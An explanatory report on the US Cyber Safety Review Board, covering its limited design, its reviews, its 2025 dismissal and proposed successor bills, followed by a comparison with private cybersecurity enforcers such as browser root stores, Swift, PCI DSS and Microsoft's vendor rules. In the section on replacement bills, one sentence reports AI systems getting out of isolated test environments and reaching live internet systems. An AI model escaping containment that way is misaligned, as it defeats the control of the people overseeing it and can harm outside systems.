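Security experts had wanted a cyber version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for decades, according to ProPublica. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that must by law investigate every major aviation accident and publish the causes. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often act on its reports. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), described a similar purpose for the new board, on the grounds that organizations too often repeat past mistakes.

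Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later sat on the board. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, calls the resemblance to the NTSB loose. A president cannot appropriate money or grant subpoena power by executive order, so the board had no budget of its own and could not compel companies to hand over documents. It also had no corps of inspectors. Wheeler and the security specialist Adam Shostack, in *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, put it at about five full-time staff and $2.8 million, compared with 400 staff and $153 million for the NTSB. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board had no full-time staff, perhaps because the people who supported it worked for CISA.

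The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) allowed up to 20 members, and CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists 15. Eight came from government agencies and seven from the private sector, and none were paid for the work. Robert Silvers, an under secretary at DHS, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. The private members were not supposed to represent their employers. DHS exempted the board from the law on federal advisory committees because its members would handle classified and confidential material, but it promised to publish the board's advice whenever possible.

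The board could not choose its own cases. CISA's FAQ, *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), explains that DHS had to convene the board after any incident serious enough for the government to form a special coordination group. Otherwise, only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign a review. These officials considered how severe an incident was, whether it exposed wider weaknesses, and whether others had already analysed it in public.

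Members had to step aside from any review that examined their employer's products or a competitor's, or that involved their own finances. DHS's career ethics lawyers made these decisions. According to CISA, they removed four members from the Microsoft review, leaving twelve. ProPublica counted six recusals, three of them by officials whose agencies sent replacements, so CISA and ProPublica may have counted replacements differently. The rule protected the board's fairness but reduced its expertise. Greene says recusals were frequent because the board deliberately drew its members from the technology sector, and he wants a future board to be able to add temporary voting members.

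DHS knew the board was weak. The department's draft legislation, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have written the board into law and given it dedicated funding, full-time staff and a limited subpoena power that only its federal members could vote to use. A year later the bill still had no sponsor in Congress.

### Why the board never reviewed SolarWinds

The order published in the Federal Register directed the board to begin with the SolarWinds compromise, the hacking campaign that had led the government to form a coordination group in December 2020. The board was to make recommendations within 90 days of its establishment. When it started work in February 2022, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, instead assigned it to review a newly discovered flaw in the Log4j software. The White House agreed to the change.

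Silvers told ProPublica that government and industry had already "closely studied" SolarWinds, and that he wanted the board to work where there was more to learn. DHS also called the 90-day deadline unachievable. That was probably true, since the Log4j review took about five months and the Microsoft review longer, but a tight deadline justified asking for more time rather than dropping the case.

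A draft report by the Government Accountability Office concluded that the board had not done the review the president ordered and recommended that DHS assign it. DHS argued that references to SolarWinds in the Log4j report, together with earlier research by CISA, had met the order's intent. In the final version, published in April 2024, the auditors marked the requirement as fully implemented, accepting the Log4j report and a 2021 review by the National Security Council as substitutes. The Log4j report mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. The National Security Council review is secret, and the auditors had not read it, though they had interviewed people who worked on it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the field needed a detailed public account and that a secret report could not provide one.

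Senator Ron Wyden suspected that the board avoided SolarWinds because a review would have documented negligence by the government, whose defences had missed the intrusion. Nobody has produced evidence of such a motive, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because federal officials held most of the board's seats and other federal officials picked its cases.

A review of SolarWinds might also have led the board to examine Microsoft sooner. The intruders had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, and a whistleblower told ProPublica that the company had known about the flaw and refused to fix it. Microsoft did not dispute his account, but said it gave every security issue due diligence. Wyden thought real oversight after SolarWinds might have prevented the Chinese intrusion of 2023. DHS replied that the two incidents were quite different, which is true of the technical faults. But the board's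 main finding about the 2023 intrusion concerned Microsoft's security culture, and a thorough study of SolarWinds might have reached the same finding two years earlier. Without subpoena power, though, the board might have missed the whistleblower, as every other review of SolarWinds did.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

In its July 2022 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board described Log4j as a free, open-source component that developers have built into millions of systems. A flaw in Log4j, made public in December 2021, could let attackers break into those systems remotely. The board called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability", meaning that unpatched copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*.

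The Log4j flaw had done less damage by then than experts had predicted. The board found no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. Most of the harm was the repair work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on it, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Log4j is therefore a good example of diffuse harm. Thousands of organizations each paid their own staff to find and replace the same component, and none lost enough to make headlines.

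The board made 19 recommendations to companies, government bodies and open-source developers. It could not do much more, because no single vendor was responsible for the flaw's spread.

For the second review, in December 2022, Easterly chose Lapsus$, a loose extortion group that had used simple techniques to break into large organizations, including hospitals and manufacturers. The board recommended login methods that resist phishing and better security at phone companies, partly to stop SIM swaps, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to another phone and then receives the victim's login codes. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules against SIM swaps, and its chair credited the board's recommendation. This was the clearest case of the board's advice becoming binding, and it happened because phone companies already had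 a regulator that could write the rule.

Greene now thinks Lapsus$ was a poor choice because industry already knew the group well and the government had no special insight to add. In his view, the board should study specific incidents that only it can investigate, and otherwise wait. But a support staff cannot sit idle between cases. Greene suggests that the staff could track whether companies carry out recommendations, as the NTSB's staff do, which implies that the board did not do this regularly.

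### The Microsoft review

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading the email of American officials who dealt with China, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June. The hackers had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft's systems used to sign the digital passes that prove a user has logged in, so they could forge passes for other people's accounts. According to Greene, they took tens of thousands of emails from senior officials and could have opened almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

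Easterly assigned the case that August, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) appeared the following spring. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate, especially given how many customers depended on Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reported that the board also criticized the company for being insincere about what it knew of the breach.

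The board never established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was that the key had left its secure environment by mistake and ended up in a debugging system, where the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) noted that the company also suspected a link to a 2021 break-in but had not produced evidence for it. A subpoena would probably not have helped, since the board praised Microsoft for cooperating fully and the company did not seem to know how the key was taken.

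Microsoft accepted all of the board's recommendations. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, directed employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that security was now the company's top priority. Greene, who helped design the board, considers this a remarkable result for a board less than three years old, and probably few advisory panels have drawn such a response from so large a company. But the evidence for change consists mostly of Microsoft's own announcements. The board had no power to go back and check, whereas INPO does so after a poor evaluation.

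At the same hearing, Smith objected to giving board seats to competitors of a company under review, even though Adkins, the Google executive, had recused herself from the Microsoft review. He warned that other companies might not be as cooperative as Microsoft had been.

### Why companies grew wary during the Salt Typhoon review

The fourth review made this problem worse. In 2024 investigators discovered that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telecommunications companies, and the board began studying the intrusion while the companies were still trying to remove the hackers.

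CISA ran the board while also helping those companies respond. The board's recommendations went to the homeland security secretary through CISA's director, so most people in industry regarded the board as part of the agency. Victims feared that whatever they told CISA's responders would go straight to the people writing the report. Greene, who was then a senior CISA official and a board member, spent weeks assuring companies that the usual protections for shared information still applied and that CISA would not quietly pass what they told it to the board. He says the failure to make the board visibly independent was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design.

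The FBI and the National Security Agency also held seats on the board, but companies worried less about them. Greene was astonished that businesses would rather share embarrassing details with criminal investigators and spies than with CISA, whose only job was defence. A likely explanation is that everyone could see the FBI's and the NSA's separate purposes, while CISA's two roles were hard to tell apart. Electric utilities had hesitated for a similar reason to report problems to an information-sharing centre run by NERC, which could fine them.

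Companies also had legal reasons for caution. Wheeler and Shostack point out that firms often run breach investigations through their lawyers from the start to keep the results privileged. Firms that share those results with a review board may lose that protection in later lawsuits. Confidentiality agreements can also stop the board from naming or quoting sources. Wheeler and Shostack proposed that the board begin with incidents several years old, such as the 2017 theft of about 147 million people's records from the credit bureau Equifax, since the lawsuits would be over and the companies would have less to hide. This would have produced more candid histories, but companies would have had to wait years for the lessons.

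Greene draws a narrower conclusion. He would open a review only after the victims have contained the incident, and he would move the board's staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director. He would also bar the board from any special access to what agencies learn during a response. He wants the board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, with approval by officials outside the board, and he expects that companies would rarely resist if they knew the power existed.

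### The dismissals of January 2025

The Salt Typhoon review ended before the board could report. Within days of President Trump's inauguration, acting homeland security secretary Benjamine Huffman signed a memo immediately ending all memberships on several DHS advisory committees, including the CSRB. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes his reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

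Huffman removed the board's members, but Trump left in force the executive order that created the board, although he repealed other orders on cybersecurity. The board therefore still had its legal basis, and the secretary could appoint new members without asking Congress. DHS has not announced any. Removing the members must have saved little, since they were volunteers and the highest published figure for the board's yearly budget is a few million dollars.

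Some members of Congress wanted changes before DHS filled the seats again. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to review the board's structure first. MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board* reports his concern that industry experts, who deal with CISA regularly, might court its director for an appointment and then investigate their competitors. He was also concerned that Congress and the public could not see how CISA chose members or why some stepped aside, and that companies might refuse to cooperate with a panel of their rivals.

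Garbarino's complaint about secrecy was fair, since DHS would not tell ProPublica why the officials had recused themselves from the Microsoft review. His worry about rivals is harder to resolve, because anyone who understands how a large technology company works has probably worked for one. INPO also borrows inspectors from other utilities, but few of those utilities competed with each other when it began, whereas Google and Microsoft compete for the same customers.

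In May 2025, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin asked Noem to re-establish the board. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that they called the board vital to national security and to the response to threats such as Salt Typhoon.

### The outages of November 2026

Four large organizations had serious computer failures within six days in November 2026. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes what each has disclosed.

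Microsoft's email service was disrupted worldwide for most of a day from 12 November. In a preliminary report, the company traced the outage to a hidden defect in a fix it had rolled out to its gateway servers in July. The defect caused trouble only when traffic surged while capacity was already down nearly 14 percent because of another problem. At the worst point, more than four in five servers were unresponsive. Microsoft had missed the defect partly because it tested mainly on weaker hardware.

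On the afternoon of 13 November, 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude traffic control centres became unstable, and the government halted departures at every airport in the country. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights afterwards, though the FAA says the halt did not cause all of them. Its early findings point to two sites that flooded the network with data. At one of them, in Arkansas, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The FAA switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers and paused the installations.

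In the same period, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase caused online banking delays at other large banks, and the NSA's classified internal network went down during what the agency called routine maintenance.

Officials have not linked any of the failures to hackers, and the head of US intelligence told Congress that the administration did not think they were a coordinated attack. Senator Warner suspected that artificial intelligence was exposing flaws faster than organizations' systems could absorb the fixes, and that organizations were rushing to patch them. That may explain some of the outages, but Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's trouble began with a router.

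Each organization has explained its own failure, and no federal agency has published an account of all four. The FAA is investigating its outage with L3Harris, whose router is a suspected cause. A joint review could have examined whether the failures had something in common, such as inadequate testing of updates, or were unrelated and happened to fall in the same week.

A full CSRB might not have done this. An accidental outage could qualify for review, because the board's founding order covered "significant cyber incidents", which a 2016 presidential directive defines by the harm to systems and the country, whether or not anyone attacked. But all three completed reviews dealt with hackers or with a flaw that hackers could exploit, and the board could not have assigned itself the case. Given how long its earlier reviews took, it would not have had answers by the end of November either, but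 that month no one in the country had the job of even starting a review.

### Two bills to replace the board

Lawmakers have proposed two successors. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create the first in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of isolated test environments and reached live systems on the internet. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* notes that the AI companies largely investigate such breaches themselves, which critics see as a conflict of interest. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Markey also wanted the board to examine oversight failures at companies like OpenAI.

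His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would be independent, with five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It would have subpoena power and would have to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says it would also study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymized system for people and organizations to report them. This part of the bill resembles INPO's practice of sharing lessons from one plant's failure without naming the plant.

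Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, in the week after the Microsoft and FAA outages. Hanson dates the introduction to 17 November, while Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* gives 18 November, the day the House Homeland Security Committee announced the bill with three others. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, which could open an investigation only after a majority vote. It would also set rules on members' conflicts of interest and access to information, and the board's findings would not make anyone liable in court. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases and answer regularly to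 Congress.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would address several complaints about the old board. Its conflict-of-interest rules respond to Garbarino's concern, and he supports the committee's package. Because the new board would vote on which incidents to review, it could less easily skip one, as the CSRB skipped SolarWinds. But the act would put the board back inside CISA, the arrangement that frightened companies during the Salt Typhoon response. Published accounts of the bill do not mention a subpoena power.

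Markey's bill would solve both problems but would cost more. Silvers argued in 2024 that a new agency with professional staff would be very expensive, take years to build and draw scarce experts away from the rest of government. He was defending the board he chaired, but those drawbacks are real, and Senate confirmation would add delay. He has since backed the ROOT CAUSE Act, which he calls bipartisan legislation to mandate reviews.

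As of late November 2026, both bills were in committee. They will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Silvers said many people in cybersecurity were looking to the new Congress.

### How the board differed from INPO

The CSRB investigated failures after they had happened, whereas INPO also inspects plants where nothing has gone wrong. In three years the CSRB examined one company in depth, and only after hackers had read a cabinet secretary's email. It would never have examined an equally careless cloud provider that had been lucky enough to avoid a breach.

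The board also gave no grades. Its report on Microsoft was harsh, but it did not rank the company against Google or Amazon, so a customer could not tell from it whether switching would be safer. An insurer could not have used it to set premiums either, whereas the nuclear plants' insurer uses INPO's grades to set theirs.

The board could apply pressure only through publicity. INPO works without publicity because the plants' insurer and a federal regulator back it, and the board had neither. Microsoft was unusually sensitive to a public rebuke because it sells to the government and its president had to answer to Congress. But the board's advice on Log4j went to thousands of organizations, and no one could have singled out any of them for ignoring it.

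The NTSB cannot punish airlines either, but the FAA can turn the NTSB's recommendations into rules and ground an airline that breaks them. The CSRB had similar support from a regulator only when the FCC acted on SIM swaps. No American agency regulates the security of software in general. Both bills in Congress would create boards without regulatory power, so a software company could still reject their recommendations without penalty.

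## Where private enforcement of cybersecurity took hold

The Cyber Safety Review Board could publish advice but could not make a company follow it. The cybersecurity industry does regulate itself in a few areas, where private companies set rules for other firms, check compliance and shut out some of those that fail. The clearest cases are web certificates, bank messaging, payment cards and Windows security software. In each, the enforcer is a gatekeeper, a firm or group that can shut others out of something they need.

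### DigiNotar and the browser makers

When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority vouches for the certificate. The browser accepts it only if the authority is on a list of trusted ones, called a root store, that comes with the browser or the operating system. *Certificate Transparency*, an article by Laurie, a Google engineer, counted several hundred authorities, any of which could vouch for any site. A mistake at any one of them could therefore expose the bank's customers.

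DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, began in 1998 as a collaboration among notaries. It sold ordinary web certificates and issued certificates for Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder broke into its network. The Dutch security company Fox-IT later reconstructed the attack. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traces it from DigiNotar's public web servers, breached on 17 June, to the protected network segment that held its certificate servers, reached on 1 July. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

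DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July. It revoked the ones it knew of, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month thought it had contained the problem, but it did not tell the browser makers. On 28 August somebody posted one of the remaining false certificates online, and it covered all of Google's sites. For weeks an attacker had been using it to pose as Google, probably intercepting users' traffic and possibly their passwords. The investigators found 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran.

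Investigators identified 531 false DigiNotar certificates but could not say whether there were more, because the intruder had full control of the certificate servers and had tampered with the logs, which were kept on the same machines. Nobody could tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were genuine.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar completely from its list of trusted certificate authorities within five days of the posting. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how far the breach went, and attackers were using the false certificates. Some of those certificates were for Mozilla's own site for browser add-ons. The announcement contrasts DigiNotar with Comodo, another authority that had wrongly issued certificates earlier that year. Comodo reported the problem at once, and Mozilla kept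 it on the list.

The Dutch government had asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates DigiNotar issued for public services, which the government believed were safe. Mozilla agreed, but dropped this exemption after the government audited the firm and withdrew its assurance. Forstrom (2011) reports in *Microsoft updates Security Advisory 2607712* that Microsoft stopped trusting five DigiNotar root certificates on every supported version of Windows. The Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, acted later, ending DigiNotar's registration on 14 September in its *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener* (2011). A court declared the company bankrupt six days later, and its American parent, VASCO, expected to lose between $3.3 million and $4.8 million.

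INPO pressed Peach Bottom's owner for more than two years without success. The browser makers removed DigiNotar within days and did not need a regulator, but their speed hurt bystanders. Laurie writes that the removal stopped the Dutch from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and buying electricity on the international market, among other things. A reader commenting on Mozilla's announcement objected that one organization should not be judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. His answer is less convincing when the main browser makers all act together, as they did here.

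### Common rules and public logs

In November 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers formed in 2006, adopted the first common rules for ordinary web certificates. The CA/Browser Forum (2011) quoted one member describing a "multiyear effort" by more than 50 organizations, so the work had started well before the DigiNotar break-in, though the break-in may have hurried the vote.

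The rules cover how an authority verifies a customer's identity, how it secures its own systems, and what audits it must undergo. According to the CA/Browser Forum's ballot notice, a proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast by the authorities and half of those cast by the browser makers to pass. Neither side could therefore impose rules on the other through the Forum. The Forum also could not enforce the rules, which are not binding until software suppliers adopt and enforce them, according to its *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011). It therefore asked browser makers to make the rules a condition of entry to their root stores, and asked the two main audit schemes to write criteria for checking compliance.

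Google's own technical response was Certificate Transparency, a system that records certificates in public logs that anyone can read and that even the log's operator cannot secretly alter. Laurie argues that nobody knows how to make an authority completely safe from attack, so he and his colleagues set out to make false certificates impossible to hide. The log's software computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each certificate, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any old entry would change this final hash. With a short list of intermediate hashes, anyone can confirm that a certificate is in the log, or that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

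A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time. The browser refuses a certificate that lacks these timestamps. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* presents the project as a response to DigiNotar and similar attacks. Google started its first log in March 2013. Chrome began requiring timestamps for every certificate issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple followed that October. General enforcement came nearly seven years after the DigiNotar break-in because a sudden requirement would have cut users off from large numbers of websites.

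### Symantec, Entrust and other expulsions

In 2017 the logs provided evidence against some large companies, showing that the Chinese authority WoSign and its affiliate StartCom had backdated certificates and that the American company Symantec had wrongly issued thousands. Browser makers stopped trusting all three, and in 2019 a French authority, Certinomis, as well. In 2011 the Forum had named 13 authorities that had already committed to the common rules. Browser makers later stopped trusting three of them, Symantec, StartCom and Entrust, so the commitment alone did not reliably predict an authority's conduct.

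Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November. The decision did not follow a break-in; Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and no measurable progress after public incident reports. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, telling customers that the events behind the decision had "no security implications". He may have been right about the individual lapses, but Google argued that a company that keeps failing to correct small faults is a risk to everyone who relies on it. INPO took a similar view of Peach Bottom's managers.

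In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024), Google told Entrust that it might regain trust if it showed genuine change. But Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* lists two Entrust root certificates under a competitor, Sectigo, and announces the end of their use for websites.

The logs also made expulsion less disruptive to websites and their users, so browser makers could carry out the threat more readily. In 2011 Mozilla could not safely keep accepting DigiNotar's older certificates, because nobody could be sure which were genuine and an attacker might have forged the dates on some. By 2024 Chrome could read the date of issue from the log's timestamp instead of trusting the authority. It refused Entrust's new certificates and accepted the old ones until they expired, which gave websites months to find another supplier.

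Browser makers have expelled certificate authorities fairly often. *Exploring Browser Distrust*, a post on the certificate security blog Unmitigated Risk, calculates that they do so about once every 1.23 years. In 2025 Google withdrew Chrome's default trust in two more, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. In 2026 Google found that a root certificate belonging to the Spanish firm Firmaprofesional broke a newer Chrome rule, and it set a cut-off date of 30 September. The firm chose to withdraw the root rather than ask for an exemption, according to the case file on Mozilla Bugzilla, the public tracker where authorities report their failures.

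Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* counts 1,690 compliance incidents on that tracker between 2014 and 2025, or about 140 a year. The number probably reflects both carelessness by certificate authorities and their honest reporting of small errors. INPO's members get more privacy, but outsiders can learn far more about a certificate authority's mistakes than about a reactor's.

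Public certificate logs help catch improper certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare without its permission. The address runs a widely used service for looking up website names. Cloudflare had offered its customers a log-monitoring service since 2019, but its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of the certificates from outsiders and found no evidence that anyone had abused them. Microsoft trusted Fina, although the blog Unmitigated Risk argues that the firm fell well short of Microsoft's requirement that an authority provide broad value to customers. This exposed users of Microsoft's browser but not users of browsers with stricter lists of trusted authorities.

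Governments may also limit what browser makers can do. A European Union regulation on digital identity obliges browsers to accept certificate providers that member states have approved. Fina was also on the EU's approved list. Critics quoted in *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) say that Mozilla's requirements are more rigorous and transparent than the EU's, that its audits are stricter, and that the obligation would replace the browser makers' security judgement. An amendment was meant to protect browser makers' freedom to keep the web secure.

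### Bank messaging after the Bangladesh theft

Swift, a cooperative owned by its member banks, runs the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions. In 2016 thieves used stolen Swift credentials at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to send fraudulent instructions and took about $81 million. Elevate Consult, a firm that advises banks on compliance, says the theft led Swift to create its Customer Security Programme. *Swift Customer Security Programme v2024*, by the accounting firm BDO, traces the programme to several breaches at financial institutions. These accounts are compatible, since the Bangladesh theft may have led Swift to act on the other breaches too.

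The weakness was at the customer's end, so Swift wrote rules for its customers. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use the network, and all must follow its mandatory controls. In 2024 there were 25 of these, plus seven advisory ones. Every user must submit a statement of its compliance between July and December each year, Deloitte explains. Swift later required an independent assessment to back up the statement, according to Protiviti's *SWIFT Security Attestation*. In 2025 Biden tried to add a similar check to the American government's rules for software suppliers, but Trump cancelled it before it began.

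The independent assessor can be an outside firm or a qualified department of the bank itself, such as its internal auditors. INPO, by contrast, does not allow anyone from the utility under review to sit on the inspection team.

Swift can cut a bank off, and it disconnected several Russian banks in 2022 when EU sanctions required it to. In its security programme, however, much of the pressure comes from supervisors and other banks. Supervisors can see a bank's results, and other banks can see them if the bank grants access. Other banks can also draw conclusions from a refusal. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well this works because the results are not public. One good sign is that another operator adopted a similar scheme. The Swiss National Bank set security requirements for participants in the Swiss payment system in 2022, and the first independent assessments followed in 2024, according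 to PwC's *Your guide to SWIFT and SIC EPS attestations 2025*.

The Bangladesh theft affected the trust that Swift sells. If banks could no longer assume that a Swift message came from the bank named on it, the network would be of little use to any of them. Swift warns its users that attackers can easily repeat an attack on one company elsewhere. The size of the loss does not explain Swift's response, because NotPetya cost Merck alone at least eight times as much as the thieves took in Bangladesh, and companies answered it with voluntary pledges.

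### Payment cards

The payment card industry adopted its security rules without a disaster to prompt them. Card fraud is a diffuse harm, made up of many small thefts that rarely make the news. But American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, so most of the loss falls on merchants and on banks, which are the card networks' customers. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three smaller networks merged their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data.

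The standard has 12 main requirements. Larger merchants hire an approved assessor each year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. The networks usually have no direct contract with a merchant, so they fine the bank that handles its card payments, and the bank passes the fine on under its own contract with the merchant. A merchant that loses its bank can no longer take cards. This lets a few networks enforce the standard on millions of merchants.

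Compliance has been poor, at least by the strictest measure. Verizon, which sells assessments, has published the share of organizations that still met every requirement when assessors checked them between annual reviews:

| Year of data | Share in full compliance |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |

The 2014 figure comes from Security Magazine, those for 2015 to 2017 from Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*, and the last from Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The figures are based on a few hundred assessments a year, and the mix of companies may have changed, so some of the swings may not be real. A company that misses a single requirement also counts as failing. Even so, about half or more of the organizations failed in most of these years, more than a decade after the standard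 began.

The 2019 figure is old, and Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report key insights* (2024) uses a different measure. It finds that only about half of the organizations surveyed could keep up regular testing of their systems, and about half could maintain secure systems and software. A stricter version of the standard has since taken effect, and Verizon gave 31 March 2025 as the deadline for meeting it.

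Security Magazine reported in 2015 that most companies upgraded their security only as the annual check approached. Verizon's own assessors, quoted in Digital Transactions, said that a pass proves only that a company could show compliance "at that moment", for the sites and systems they sampled. Card networks also have a reason to be lenient with merchants, because they earn money from every sale. A network that expels a supermarket loses the supermarket's business, whereas a browser maker loses little by expelling a certificate authority, since websites can buy certificates elsewhere.

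### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion, roughly half the usual estimate for NotPetya's total damage.

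One faulty product could do this because CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Software there can watch for attackers, but a fault in it crashes the whole computer. Microsoft had long been uneasy about letting other companies' code run in the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows expert, told CIO Dive that Microsoft's existing safeguards, including testing requirements, were "not bulletproof".

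Microsoft invited security vendors to a summit that September. In November it announced that it and its partners would adopt new practices under the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for antivirus makers (Microsoft, 2024). Vendors have to release updates in stages and monitor each stage for problems, which should limit how many customers receive a bad update before it is stopped. *Ensuring Protection & Compatibility Amid Microsoft's MVI 3.0 Changes*, published by the antivirus maker Comodo, adds that vendors must test rigorously and hold incident response drills. Comodo reads the rules as encouraging vendors to leave the kernel without banning them from it.

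Microsoft is also building a platform that lets security products run outside the Windows kernel, like ordinary applications. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) promised vendors a preview. Dark Reading reported that CrowdStrike took part in the discussions and welcomed the plans.

In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft vice president David Weston said that a vendor has to comply to remain a member in good standing. He said Microsoft had pushed dozens of vendors to meet the requirements, while others were taking longer. Microsoft has a conflict of interest because it competes with these vendors in selling security software. The only public evidence that the rules work comes from statements by Microsoft and the vendors.

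The CrowdStrike failure had no attacker, so governments had nobody to sanction or indict. Vendors could not treat CrowdStrike as the unlucky target of a foreign intelligence service, as they could SolarWinds, so the discussion went straight to how companies test and release software. Utilities also had to look at their own methods after Three Mile Island because they had nobody else to blame.

But the lack of an attacker probably mattered less than Microsoft's position. An attacker, apparently spying on Iranians, breached DigiNotar, and the browser makers still blamed the company and dropped it. CrowdStrike caused its own failure but kept its place in Microsoft's programme. After that accident, security vendors came together at Microsoft's invitation and did not form a body of their own. One large accident is weak evidence about accidents in general.

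### Why these gatekeepers acted

All four gatekeepers suffered when other firms failed. The false certificates targeted Google's users and Mozilla's own site, the Bangladesh thieves made Swift messages less trustworthy, card fraud fell on the networks' customers, and people whose computers crashed in July 2024 saw a Windows error screen. Each gatekeeper could also change the terms for using its product without a new law or the consent of every firm affected. The companies behind the certificate system acted largely in their own interest, but *WebPKI and governance of Trust* (2023) describes the system as a case of private companies supplying a good that the whole world shares.

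A single incident can prompt a gatekeeper to act, but it is not always what starts the rules. Swift and Microsoft each wrote new requirements after one notorious failure. DigiNotar was removed within days, but the certificate rules were already in draft, and the card networks acted on accumulated losses. A gatekeeper with a stake in others' security may not need a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island, since a smaller incident or steady financial losses can be enough to make it act.

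### What INPO does that gatekeepers don't

| Body | Who checks | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its own staff and engineers from other plants, on site | The plant's owner; other chief executives and the insurer see grades |
| Browser makers | Outside auditors, the browser makers, and anyone reading the logs | Mostly the public |
| Swift | Outside assessors or the bank's own staff | Supervisors, and other banks with permission |
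| Card networks | Hired assessors, or the merchant itself | The merchant's bank and the networks |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and the vendor |

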